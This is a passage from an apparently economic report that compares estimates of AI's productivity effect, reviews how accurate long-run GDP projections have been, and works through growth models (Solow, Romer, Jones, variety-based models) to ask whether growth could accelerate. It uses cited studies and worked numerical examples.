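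De Munnik and colleagues project that world potential output will grow 3.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2029. That is about 0.2 percentage points more than they projected a year earlier for 2026 to 2028, mainly because they estimate a larger effect from AI. World growth still doesn't accelerate in their projection, because ageing populations and tariffs offset the gain. In the United States, potential growth falls from 2.9 percent in 2024 to 2.3 percent in 2026 and then settles at about 2.4 percent.

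Their projection also includes American technology companies' heavy investment in data centres, which the formula leaves out. The data centres add to the capital stock, and so to potential output, regardless of how AI affects the productivity of the firms that use it.

### Why the method gives a bounded level effect

The formula gives a one-time rise in the level of productivity, which economists then spread over about ten years. All these estimates are therefore stated as extra growth per year, which can make them look like a lasting change in the growth rate. The table converts the yearly figures back into levels.

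| Estimate | Measure | Points per year | Gain in level after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| CBO, as reported by AEI | Productivity | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Bank of Canada staff, euro area | TFP | 0.2 | 2.0% |
| Bank of Canada staff, United States | TFP | 0.4 | 4.1% |
| OECD 2024, United States | TFP | 0.25 to 0.6 | 2.5% to 6.2% |
| OECD, December 2026 | Productivity | 0.2 to 0.6 | 2.0% to 6.2% |
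| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 0.68 | 6.8% |
| OECD 2025, most exposed G7 countries | Labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 | 4.1% to 14% |

Even the largest gain, 14 percent, equals less than seven years of ordinary growth at 2 percent a year. Once all the firms that will adopt AI have done so, the formula adds no further growth, and the economy returns to its old growth rate. The MIT Stone Center makes the same point about its calculator, whose yearly rate applies only within the period the user chooses.

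The formula also has a ceiling. If firms used AI for every exposed task and it cut the labour cost of those tasks to zero, TFP would rise by 10.7 percent with Acemoglu's figures for exposure and the labour share, and by 34 percent, or about 3 points a year for ten years, with Aghion and Bunel's. Anyone who expects a larger gain has to either assume that AI can do a larger share of tasks or use a different model.

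The estimated gain depends heavily on when the list of tasks was drawn up. The OECD's ratings are based on what language models could do in 2023. If AI becomes able to do more, the share of exposed tasks rises and economists have to recalculate, as the Bank of Canada team did when it raised its estimate in 2026. A long series of such revisions would add up to a much larger gain than any single calculation shows, and while the series lasted, the growth rate would appear to have risen permanently.

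The formula leaves out new products and new kinds of work because it weights each saving by what the economy already spends on a task. If AI helps a company discover a new medicine, the formula counts only the savings on laboratory work.

The formula treats research in general the same way. If an economy spends 3 percent of GDP on research and AI makes research 30 percent cheaper, the formula gives a gain of 0.9 percent, no matter how many inventions follow. It therefore cannot capture the possibility that faster research raises growth for decades. De Munnik and colleagues list innovation in other industries among the reasons AI's effect could exceed their estimate.

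Like the OECD's Long-Term Model, the formula lacks the feedback that accelerating growth would need. It would produce a bounded estimate even if growth were about to explode, so its low estimates are weak evidence against explosive growth.

### The case for relying on measured effects

The main argument for the method is that its central input comes from experiments with real workers, and other economists can check each of the remaining inputs separately. Surveys show how many firms use AI, and the spread of electricity, computers and mobile phones gives some idea of how fast that number might rise. A model of self-improving technology needs parameters that nobody has measured nearly as well. This is a good reason for a finance ministry planning a ten-year budget to start with the formula.

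Filippucci and colleagues chose their 30 percent with some caution, since researchers may tend to run experiments on tasks where AI works especially well. Experiments can also understate the gains, because they usually give workers a new tool but leave the rest of the firm as it was, and so miss whatever firms might gain by reorganising around AI.

Some critics think forecasters are already counting on too much from AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that growth projections increasingly treat the gains from AI as significant based on one reading of American labour productivity. Productivity has grown 2.4 percent a year since 2022, up from about 1.3 percent between 2013 and 2019. This criticism applies less to the formula, which doesn't use the recent productivity figures. The formula's weaker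 point is the choice of exposure and adoption rates. That choice accounts for most of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, and experiments on individual workers can't settle it.

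## How accurate have long-run projections been, and could they foresee a break?

None of the OECD's long-run projections has reached its end date, so economists can only compare the early years with what happened and see how later editions revised the rest. The projections have been fairly accurate for the early years, but the OECD has since lowered them for later decades. Growth in the leading economies has stayed in a fairly narrow range for over a century, so this record can't show how accurate a projection would be if the trend broke.

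### The OECD's earlier projections

*Long-Run GDP Growth Framework and Scenarios for the World Economy*, an early OECD paper, projected that world GDP would grow by about 3.75 percent a year from 2005 to 2050, measured at purchasing power parities. The OECD's *Looking to 2060* (2012) lowered the projection to about 3 percent a year over the half century to 2060.

The table compares both projections with a path that uses actual growth up to 2024 and the OECD's current baseline after that. Actual growth averaged roughly 3.4 percent a year from 2005 and 3.2 percent from 2011, according to International Monetary Fund figures.

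| Projection | Average growth | Projected rise in output | Actual growth to 2024, then current baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2050 | 3.75% | 5.2 times | 3.5 times |
| 2011 to 2060 | 3% | 4.3 times | 3.4 times |

Under the OECD's newer projection, world output in 2050 would be about a third lower than the first projection implied. Actual output in 2024 was only about 6 percent below a steady 3.75 percent path, and the 2012 projection had been slightly too low. Most of each gap therefore comes from a change in what the OECD expects, and the newer view could turn out to be the wrong one.

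Three kinds of error can throw off a projection like this. Errors in population are usually the smallest over a few decades, because everyone who will be over 25 in 2050 is already alive. These errors affect total output more than output per person. The 2012 projection put population growth at only 0.3 percent a year, but its world total covered 42 countries and left out most of Africa, so its population figures are hard to compare with today's.

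Errors in projecting productivity growth at the frontier affect the projections for every country and compound over time. In 2012 the OECD assumed that technology would advance 1.3 percent a year, not counting better schooling. Its current assumption is 1 percent with schooling included, after a cut from 1.5 percent in 2019. Annual growth that is 0.3 percentage points lower from 2024 to 2060 reduces output in 2060 by about 10 percent, roughly half of the gap in the table's second row. The OECD's working hypothesis in 2012 was that the financial crisis had lowered the level of output but not its trend growth rate. It makes a similar assumption today when it lets the recent productivity slowdown fade out of its projections.

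The rest of the gap comes mainly from catch-up growth and the different set of countries. The 2018 baseline, *The Long View*, also runs to 2060 and predates the cut to 1 percent. It is too recent to judge, especially with a pandemic in its second year.

### How quickly fast growth fades

Catch-up growth is hard to project because countries rarely keep growing fast for long. Pritchett and Summers (2014) compared growth in GDP per person across decades from 1950 to 2010, in up to 142 countries, in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*. A country that grew 1 percentage point faster than others in one decade grew only about 0.3 points faster in the next. Past growth explained 6 to 13 percent of the variation in the following decade's growth. With two decades in between, the relationship almost disappeared.

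Suppose the average country grows 2 percent a year and one country grows 9 percent. The best guess is that 0.3 of that 7-point lead carries over to the next decade, which gives growth of about 4 percent a year. The OECD's 2012 projections, as Pritchett and Summers report them, instead had GDP per person growing 6.6 percent a year in China and 6.7 percent in India from 2011 to 2030. China's GDP was 8.9 trillion dollars in 2013. By 2033 it would have reached 60 trillion at its growth rate of the time, or 36 trillion at 7 percent.

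China's official figures imply growth per person of 5 to 6 percent a year in the decade after 2013, well above what the simple rule gives but below the OECD's average. The rule describes what happens across many countries, and a single country can depart from it by several percentage points.

Pritchett and Summers blame many famous forecasting errors on treating a country's recent growth as a permanent trait. Paul Samuelson's 1961 textbook said the Soviet economy had a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s, and in the late 1980s many people expected Japan to keep outcompeting the world.

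The OECD's current model is much less prone to this mistake because in it only about 31 percent of a country's momentum remains after a decade, very close to Pritchett and Summers's 0.3.

### Scores for five- and ten-year forecasts

Economists have published far more evaluations of short forecasts than of long ones. CBO (2013) reviewed its five-year forecasts since the early 1980s and found they typically missed real output growth by 1.2 percentage points a year, which adds up to about 6 percent of GDP over five years. CBO lists recessions, changes in productivity trends and swings in oil prices among the causes of its large errors. CBO now adds 0.1 percentage points a year to its growth projection for AI, a twelfth of the typical error.

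CBO's baselines run for ten years, but CBO (2023) and CBO (2025) evaluate only the first two years and the first five years. Over five years, a gradual change in productivity growth has little time to affect GDP, and a single recession can account for most of the forecast error.

Ten-year forecasts from Japan give a slightly longer test. Morikawa (2020), in *Most Long-Term Growth Forecasts by Economics Researchers Biased Upwards*, used a 2006–2007 survey of academic economists and about 100 professional forecasters, and found that most of the researchers expected too much growth. Part of this may be bad luck, since the global financial crisis hit soon after they answered. But neither this survey nor the OECD's revisions suggest that economists habitually underestimate growth.

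### A statistical model of 113 countries

Since point projections miss by this much, some economists estimate a range of outcomes instead. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, used GDP per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They smoothed out fluctuations shorter than about 15 years and split what remained into two parts:

log of GDP per person = common factor + country's own term

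The common factor follows average income in the OECD countries, so it represents the frontier. Its growth rate can drift up or down for decades before returning towards a long-run average. The country's own term measures how far the country is above or below the common factor, and usually changes very slowly. For the typical OECD country, an unusual gap would take more than 300 years to shrink by half.

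The model's median projection is for world GDP per person to grow 2.0 percent a year over the next century, with a two-thirds chance of growth between 1.1 and 3.0 percent. At the lower rate, people in a hundred years would be 3 times as rich as today, and at the higher rate 19 times. For the United States, the two-thirds range is 0.6 to 2.7 percent over 50 years. The OECD's baseline implies growth of about 1.4 percent a year per person up to 2100, which is in the lower half of the world range.

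Much of the range's width comes from an assumption about how far the frontier's growth rate tends to drift. Müller and colleagues had to specify this in advance, and chose a distribution centred on a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. The estimate hardly changed after they added 118 years of data. A different starting assumption would have produced a noticeably wider or narrower range, and they acknowledge that other economists might choose a different one.

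They also tested the model by estimating it on data up to 1977 and comparing its predictions with later growth. Relative to the frontier, about half of the countries ended up in the bottom quarter of their predicted range, so its predictions for them had been too high. Versions estimated on data up to 1987 and 1997 did better. For the frontier itself, the test gives only six overlapping results, all from a period without a break.

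### Asking economists directly

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) combined a statistical approach with a survey of experts. According to ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth, and its potential climate effects*, 16 economists gave forecasts for the world, the United States, China and three income groups, to 2050 and to 2100. The study's estimate of growth per person to 2100 is 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. That implies about a two-thirds chance of growth between roughly 1.0 and 3.2 percent, a range close to Müller and colleagues' result.

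*Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, 2015) gives more detail from an earlier stage, when 11 economists had answered. Each gave five percentiles for average growth, from the 10th to the 90th. Christensen fitted a bell curve to each economist's answers and then another to the average of all the answers.

The economists disagreed widely. One expected world GDP per person to grow by 0.6 percent a year up to 2100, and another expected 4.3 percent. They also differed in how confident they were. The curve fitted to one economist's forecast has a standard deviation of only 0.17 percentage points, while the curves for two others have standard deviations above 2 points.

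The method of combining the economists' forecasts has a large effect on the estimated chance of very fast growth. At 5 percent a year, output per person would rise about 80-fold between 2010 and 2100. The combined curve gives a 0.9 percent chance of at least that much growth. Calculating the chance from each economist's own curve and averaging the 11 results gives about 5 percent, more than half of it from one economist. Averaging the percentiles mostly hides the minority who took very fast growth seriously. Both figures are imprecise because they rely on the shape of a bell curve well beyond the percentiles the economists were asked for.

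Survey respondents also received historical growth rates, but only for 1900 to 2000. Christensen notes that their combined answers resemble recent history more than distant history. The standard deviation of hundred-year growth rates from 1000 to 2000 was 1.5 points, compared with 1.15 in the combined answers.

### The case for extrapolating

American income per person has grown by close to 2 percent a year since about 1870. That long-run average has changed little despite the electrification of factories and homes, the spread of cars and computers, the Great Depression, and two world wars.

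American GDP per person grew 1.4 percent a year from 1901 to 1930, 2.2 percent from 1931 to 1960, 2.5 percent from 1961 to 1990 and 1.5 percent from 1991 to 2017, according to Müller and colleagues. An economist in 1960 who assumed that growth would continue at its average since 1901, 1.8 percent a year, would have predicted GDP per person in 2017 to within about 12 percent, without knowing anything about microchips or the internet.

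Long-run averages also predicted better than recent trends. Someone in 1990 who extended the trend of the previous 30 years would have overestimated income in 2017 by 30 percent. Using the average since 1901 would have cut the error to 15 percent.

A defender of extrapolation can go further and argue that major inventions keep growth at 2 percent, because each new technology brings gains as those from the last one run out. On this view, AI is the next such technology, and growth would slow without it. People who expect AI to do much more have to explain why it differs from electricity, which also spread to almost every industry and changed how people worked. Productivity figures from the computer age do little to support their case, since American growth per person was slower after 1990 than before.

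This is a strong reason not to expect a break merely because a technology is impressive. It is weaker evidence that breaks don't happen, because the period starts after the largest one on record.

### A projection made in 1750

The same method would have done badly in eighteenth-century England. Economic historians have reconstructed output per person back to the Middle Ages. The figures below are rounded and in 1990 dollars. The later ones are for Britain or the United Kingdom, which makes little difference to the comparison.

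| 1300 | 1400 | 1500 | 1600 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,550 | 1,700 | 2,100 | 4,500 |

A trend line from 1300 to 1750 rises 0.18 percent a year. Extended to 1900, it gives about 2,200 dollars, half the actual figure. A forecaster who ignored data from before 1600 would have got about 2,600 dollars, still more than 40 percent too low.

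The error grew slowly. In 1800, half a century after the forecast, output per person was only about 13 percent above the longer trend line. The historical figures are uncertain enough that a forecaster could easily have concluded that the method was working.

An error band based on past growth would not have helped much in foreseeing the break. Over the four centuries from 1300 to 1700, growth averaged 0.38, 0, 0 and 0.34 percent a year. These rates have a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a band of two standard deviations would have reached 0.6 percent. Growth from 1750 to 1900 was just outside it, at 0.65 percent. In the twentieth century, British output per person grew about 1.5 percent a year, more than six standard deviations above the old mean. A bell curve fitted to the earlier centuries would have put the chance of such growth at less than one in a billion.

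This exercise uses only four observations, and the example was chosen with hindsight. A forecaster who had predicted a break in 1400 or 1500 would have been wrong for centuries. The exercise still shows that a narrow forecast band can reflect a long period without a break rather than good knowledge of what is possible.

### What an error band leaves out

A band estimated from one period describes how growth varies while the underlying process stays the same. To get the overall chance of very fast growth, one also needs the chance that the process changes:

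chance of fast growth = (1 − p) × chance under the old process + p × chance under the new one

Here p is the probability of a new regime. The combined survey curve gives a 0.9 percent chance of growth above 5 percent, which this example treats as the chance under the old regime. If someone believes there is a 10 percent chance of a new regime, and that half of such regimes would bring growth above 5 percent, the total chance of such growth is 5.8 percent. Five of those 5.8 percentage points come from the second term, which data from the old regime do not measure.

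A long period without a break puts only a loose limit on how likely one is. If the chance of a break were 0.5 percent each year, there would be a 47 percent chance of seeing none in 150 years and a 31 percent chance of at least one in the next 75. If the yearly chance were 0.1 percent, those chances would be 86 percent and 7 percent. The steady American record favours the lower rate, but not by enough to exclude the higher one.

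Müller and colleagues, who build such bands, have replies to this criticism. Their model lets the frontier's growth rate stay high or low for generations instead of assuming constant growth, and they consider the past century a useful starting point for the next. They also see an advantage in reducing most of the disagreement about the frontier to one number, the size of the drift, which a sceptic can change. This answers the charge of overconfidence about ordinary ups and downs, but it doesn't cover self-reinforcing growth, because in their model an unusual growth rate always tends to fade.

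Extreme results from a statistical model may also be artefacts. In *The Social Cost of Carbon*, Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) started from the model of Müller and colleagues to project growth to 2300. In a few simulations, growth exceeded 5 percent a year for the whole period, which would raise average income above 10 billion dollars. They judged that such results came from the model's assumptions about the shape of the distribution, not from the data. After consulting Stock, they kept growth within the limits of historical experience or of a survey of ten economists, whichever were wider. This affected less than 1 percent of the simulations at each end.

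Capping growth was a sensible fix for estimating climate damage, and few people would defend an income of 10 billion dollars as a forecast. But the cap was based partly on the fastest growth any country has achieved, so it isn't evidence that faster growth is unlikely. A similar cap set in 1750, based on growth in earlier centuries, would have ruled out the growth that occurred in the twentieth century.

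Experts can consider new technologies that have not yet affected the data, which Christensen gives as a reason for surveying them. But their answers are only as good as their reasons for expecting or dismissing a break, and readers can't learn those reasons from a percentile.

Regression to the mean implies that a burst of fast growth will fade, but it doesn't settle whether growth could rise far above trend. Pritchett and Summers measured how countries move relative to one another, and a change at the frontier would move the average itself. *Asiaphoria Meet Regression to the Mean* (2013), an earlier version of their paper, also criticises forecasters for extending recent trends too far and for underestimating how often growth changes abruptly. In the developing countries Pritchett and Summers studied, fast growers were more likely to see a sudden drop than a further jump.

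## Which growth models allow growth to keep accelerating?

A record of steady growth can't show whether growth could speed up permanently. Growth models can help, if their assumptions hold, because each one specifies what makes output grow and what would make it grow faster. Much of the difference between the models concerns one parameter, φ, which measures how existing knowledge affects the search for new knowledge.

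### Growth from capital alone

Robert Solow's model of 1956 combines a production function with an equation for capital:

dK/dt = s × Y − d × K

The left side is the change in capital per year, s is the share of income that people save, and d is the share of capital that wears out. Suppose an economy has a capital share of one third, grows 3 percent a year, saves 20 percent of its income and loses 5 percent of its capital each year. Its capital is worth 2.5 years of output. If people start saving 30 percent, growth jumps to about 4.3 percent. But each additional machine adds less output than the one before, and replacing worn-out capital uses a growing share of saving. Growth falls back to 3 percent, with output about 22 percent above its old path, so higher saving has only a level effect.

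The 3 percent comes from a growing workforce and better technology, and Solow took both as given. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) describes technology in his model as "falling from the sky". The productivity assumptions in the OECD and CBO projections work in much the same way. Growth in such a model keeps accelerating only if the economist enters a rate of technical progress that keeps rising.

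The AK model removes the diminishing returns:

Y = A × K, so growth of Y = s × A − d

Here A is the output from each unit of capital. If A is 0.35 and capital wears out at 5 percent a year, an economy that saves 20 percent of its income grows 2 percent a year, and one that saves 30 percent grows 5.5 percent. A higher saving rate therefore raises the growth rate permanently in this model. But growth keeps accelerating only if A or the saving rate keeps rising, and the saving rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

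The AK model works only if the exponent on capital is exactly 1, far above the one third that capital's share of income suggests. Economists defended this by counting skills and knowledge as capital. But then a poor country with the same saving rate and technology as a rich one grows at the same rate and never catches up. Aghion and Howitt (2008), in *Product Variety*, write that the AK approach failed to produce a convincing model of long-run growth and convergence, which led economists to build models of innovation instead. The model is still useful for an economy in which machines can do all the work, including building more machines.

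### Romer's model

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treated technology as the result of research by firms seeking profits. His model relies on the nonrivalry of ideas, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once. A million workers need a million computers to have one each, but a programmer has to write a spreadsheet program only once for all of them to use it, as Jones (2021) notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, however many people share it.

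Let A now stand for that stock, measured so that output per person is proportional to it, and let R be the number of researchers. Romer's equation is:

dA/dt = δ × R × A

The constant δ measures how productive researchers are. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth of A = δ × R

In this standard model, if 1,000 researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, 2,000 produce 4 percent. A fixed number of researchers keeps growth constant forever. If the number rises 4 percent a year, the growth rate doubles about every 18 years, from 2 percent to 16 percent in a little over half a century, which is the "Type I" explosion described earlier. Growth can therefore keep accelerating without artificial intelligence, as long as the number of researchers keeps rising.

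Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that research has not affected growth in industrial economies the way such models predict. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. In Romer's model, that should have raised growth from 2 percent to 10 percent a year, but growth did not increase. Population growth explains only part of the rise in research. According to Jones (2002), the share of American workers in R&D also tripled between 1950 and 1993, to just over three quarters of 1 percent.

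### Jones's model

Jones kept research as the source of growth and changed two exponents:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^φ

The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers contribute. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If λ is below 1, they produce less than twice as many because some researchers duplicate each other's work, as when two laboratories develop the same drug. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If φ is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier, as a better microscope helps biologists. If φ is negative, past discoveries make new ones harder, perhaps because researchers have already made the easiest ones. Romer's model is the case in which both exponents equal 1.

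Dividing by A gives:

growth of A = δ × R^λ × A^(φ−1)

When φ is below 1, more knowledge lowers the growth rate and more research raises it. If R grows at rate n and A at rate g, the research term grows at λn and the knowledge term shrinks at (1 − φ)g. The growth rate is constant when the two cancel out, so in the long run:

g = λn / (1 − φ)

Suppose λ is 1 and φ is 0, so that each researcher finds the same number of ideas per year regardless of how much people already know. A team of 1,000 adds 20 ideas a year to a stock of 1,000, so the stock grows 2 percent. When the stock reaches 2,000, the same team still adds 20 a year, so growth has fallen to 1 percent. To keep growth at 2 percent, the team has to grow 2 percent a year, as the formula implies.

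Suppose this economy doubles its research staff once and then lets it grow 2 percent a year as before. Growth jumps from 2 to 4 percent and then falls back to 2, and the stock of ideas ends up twice as large as it would have been. In Romer's model, the same increase would have doubled the growth rate permanently. In *Growth*, a review of models based on ideas, Jones (1998) notes that population size generally affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income.

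Economists call Jones's version semi-endogenous because research produces the growth but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which most models take as given. Le Van and colleagues get the same result in a model with capital and research spending as well as researchers. Saving more or spending a larger share on research changes the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

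Le Van and colleagues also find that growth in such a model can be uneven. If existing knowledge makes new discoveries much harder, an economy that gets ahead of its long-run path can find too few new ideas to replace those that become obsolete. Its knowledge then shrinks, discovery gets easier again, and the economy overshoots in the other direction. Growth in these cycles speeds up only temporarily. The most complex cycles depend on extreme parameter values, which Le Van and colleagues treat as a theoretical stress test, not an estimate.

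### A constant number of researchers

Holding R constant shows what knowledge can do by feeding on itself. The terms δ and R^λ then combine into a single constant, c:

dA/dt = c × A^φ

Setting A to 1 at the start makes c equal to the initial growth rate, g₀. When φ is not 1, dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating gives:

A = [1 + (1 − φ) × g₀ × t]^(1/(1−φ))

If φ is below 1, the expression in brackets keeps rising, so knowledge grows without limit, but its growth rate, g₀ / [1 + (1 − φ) × g₀ × t], falls towards zero. If φ is exactly 1, the equation is Romer's and knowledge grows at the constant rate g₀.

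If φ is above 1, (1 − φ) is negative and the brackets shrink over time. The exponent outside them is negative too, so A becomes infinite when the brackets reach zero. That happens at:

t = 1 / [(φ − 1) × g₀]

This is the singularity formula from the opening section, with φ − 1 as the strength of the feedback. Each case in the table starts at 2 percent growth, compounded continuously.

| φ | Knowledge after 50 years | Growth rate after 50 years | Knowledge after 100 years | What happens eventually |
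|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.6 | 0.5% | 1.9 | Growth fades |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0% | 3.0 | Growth fades |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.8% | 6.2 | Growth fades |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.0% | 7.4 | Growth stays at 2% |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.2% | 9.3 | Infinite after 500 years |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0% | Infinite | Infinite after 100 years |
| 2 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite after 50 years |

Constant growth with a fixed number of researchers therefore requires φ to be exactly 1. Romer acknowledged this, writing that "[l]inearity in A is what makes unbounded growth possible". Critics call it a knife-edge assumption because there is no obvious reason for φ to have that exact value.

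That criticism is weaker over a century than over a millennium. With φ at 0.9 or 1.1, the growth rate changes so slowly that an economist with a hundred years of imperfect data could easily mistake it for constant. The growing number of researchers is a more serious problem for Romer's model. If φ is 0.9, λ is 1 and research input grows 4 percent a year, growth rises towards 40 percent a year, and an economy that starts out growing at 2 percent reaches about 11 percent after 50 years. A φ close to 1 is therefore hard to reconcile with the post-war record, unless additional researchers contribute very little.

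Jones's model also has a knife edge, because it needs a population that grows exponentially. Jones defends this assumption on biological grounds. People, like dividing cells, reproduce in proportion to their number, so in this case the exponent of 1 has a physical basis. Jones doubts that better-educated researchers could take the place of more researchers. Twenty years of schooling makes a researcher more productive by some fixed amount. For skill to grow exponentially with constant schooling, a child whose parents had twice the skills would have to learn twice as much per hour, and Jones finds essentially no evidence of that.

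### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether φ equals 1. They calculated research productivity, the growth rate of productivity divided by the effective number of researchers, which is constant in Romer's model. They did this for the American economy as a whole, using TFP growth, and for individual industries, products and firms, using measures such as crop yields. Research productivity fell in almost every case.

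Their best-known case is computer chips, where the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s. Jones translates this into steady growth of 35 percent a year. Keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers. If φ had been 1, the added researchers would have raised the growth rate 18-fold, to about 630 percent a year.

If λ is 1, then 1 − φ is the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of productivity. Jones gets about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the American economy, so φ is about 0.8 for chips and about −2 for the economy. Each doubling of chip density raised the research needed to sustain the same growth rate by about 15 percent, while each doubling of productivity in the whole economy raised it eightfold. Research productivity in chips fell a long way mainly because chips improved so much. The feedback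 from existing knowledge was much stronger in chips than in the economy as a whole.

The economy-wide estimate implies slow growth in the long run. If research effort grows 4 percent a year, productivity eventually grows 1.3 percent a year. If growth in research effort then slows to 1 percent, productivity growth falls towards 0.3 percent, though it is still about 0.6 percent after 50 years. Jones calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20 percent of American growth since 1950. The rest came from more schooling, a better allocation of talent and other resources, and a rising share of people in research, none of which can continue forever. If only people do research, his model therefore gives more reason to expect a slowdown than an acceleration.

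The value of −2 is less certain than this calculation suggests. Trammell and Korinek point out that the data identify only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which is about one third. If λ is 1, φ is −2, but if λ is 0.3, φ is 0.1. The long-run growth rate is the same in both cases because it depends only on the ratio. But with a constant number of researchers, growth would fade more slowly if φ were 0.1.

Ekerdt and Wu, whom Trammell and Korinek cite, estimate a higher ratio of about three fifths. They adjust for the average ability of researchers, which has declined as a larger share of the population has gone into research, so that a simple count of researchers overstates how much effective effort has grown. With the higher ratio, population growth of 1 percent a year would support long-run growth of 0.6 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

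Other economists question whether ideas are getting harder to find. For *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues built a data set of American firms and their patents from 1977 to 2021. They looked separately at how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth, because Bloom and colleagues had inferred the difficulty of finding ideas from productivity growth without observing the ideas directly.

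Patents per dollar of real R&D spending rose between 1977 and 2017. A 10 percent increase in a firm's R&D spending was associated with about 2.6 percent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 percent more by 2016. The link between a firm's patents and the growth of its sales per worker didn't weaken, but the growth that firms' own patents don't explain declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from other firms' ideas.

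If patents are a fair measure of new ideas, these results count against φ being as low as −2, because at that value a growing stock of knowledge should reduce the number of new ideas per researcher. They don't show that φ is 1, because with λ at 1, any φ between 0 and 1 would also make new ideas per researcher rise, even as the growth rate per researcher falls. Patents also cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the ideas that matter most for growth might not be patented.

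A study of American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), also finds that the returns to research have risen sharply. It attributes slow growth to rivals' new technology making each firm's innovations obsolete sooner than before. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, object to the evidence from agriculture, one of the main examples in Bloom and colleagues' paper. They agree that the number of researchers rose much faster than farm productivity, but not that this shows researchers became less productive.

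These challenges are more about what causes the pattern than whether it exists. In Fort and colleagues' own data, research inputs roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. An economist who rejects a low φ still has to explain why the large increase in research did not speed up growth.

### Models with a growing variety of products

A rival group of economists offers such an explanation. Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, suggested that a larger market leads to a greater variety of technologies that solve similar problems. Researchers then spread out over more products, and each product improves no faster than before. If M is the number of products, a simple version is:

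growth of each product's quality = δ × R / M

Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, 10 on each. If the population doubles, the economy has 2,000 researchers and 200 products, still 10 on each, so quality improves at the same rate. The additional variety makes people somewhat better off, so a steadily growing population adds a steady amount to growth. Growth doesn't accelerate, and unlike in Jones's model, it continues even if the population stops growing.

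This fully explains the post-war record only if the number of products kept up with the number of researchers, which grew faster than the population. If the number of products had grown only as fast as the population, the tripling of the share of workers in research would have tripled the number of researchers per product.

Bloom and colleagues' results for individual products are another problem for the simple version, in which a constant research team keeps improving its product at a constant rate. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) respond in *Resetting the Innovation Clock* with a model in which firms eventually run out of ways to improve a product, and new firms replace it with one that has more room for improvement. For example, film camera makers had already made most of the possible improvements by the time digital cameras made new ones possible. In this model, ideas can get harder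 to find within every product line while the economy grows at a constant rate.

Their equation for growth in consumption per person is:

g = n / (θ − 1) + growth of average quality

Here n is population growth and θ measures how easily consumers switch between products. When the model is calibrated to American data, growth falls from 2 percent to 1.78 percent a year if population growth drops from 1 percent to zero. A 10 percent subsidy for improving products would raise long-run growth by half a percentage point. In both cases, growth moves from one constant rate to another. These results depend on new products starting out at a quality proportional to the current average. If they started at a fixed level instead, average quality would stop rising and the model would behave like Jones's.

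Philip Trammell, Korinek's co-author, found that such models oddly imply an economy could grow faster by making fewer products. In the example above, the economy could move all 1,000 researchers to 10 of its 100 products. Each of those would then have 100 researchers and improve ten times as fast. People would lose variety once, but the faster improvement would compound and soon make up for it. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* shows that in almost all of these models, an economy could produce infinite output in arbitrarily little time by shrinking its range of products quickly enough. He says this takes the mathematics too literally, since researchers can't switch fields instantly. But even with some friction, concentrating research would be enormously valuable in these models, and it seems unlikely that every country and large firm has missed the opportunity.

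Trammell sees two ways to resolve the problem, with different consequences for automation. One is to assume that additional researchers on the same product soon contribute almost nothing. No team, however large, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If efficiency can rise only at some maximum rate, then even full automation of work and research would not produce a singularity. Growth would still accelerate, because machines would build more machines and get more efficient at it. If that efficiency rose 2 percent a year and output initially grew 20 percent a year, growth would reach roughly 40 percent a year after 35 years.

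The other possibility is that economies have wasted most of their research. Each entrepreneur needs a product of their own to earn a profit, so much research goes into slightly different versions of the same thing. Automated researchers that coordinated well could then speed up growth dramatically, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell considers this possibility much less plausible.

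Trammell has since become more sceptical of this approach. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), he calculates that, under standard assumptions, permanently cutting variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as making everyone about 100 times richer. He also calls the assumption of severely diminishing returns empirically questionable, and concludes that growing product variety is not the main reason growth has failed to accelerate. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues avoid the problem by capping how fast any product can improve, so their model depends on a version of that assumption. Variety-based models therefore look less likely than Jones's to be the main explanation, although they may well explain part of the pattern.

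### Research input as the limit

In Jones's model, the growth rate of knowledge rises whenever λ times the growth rate of research input exceeds (1 − φ) times the growth rate of knowledge. If φ is below 1, faster knowledge growth soon makes the two quantities equal, so growth can keep accelerating only if research input grows at an ever faster rate.

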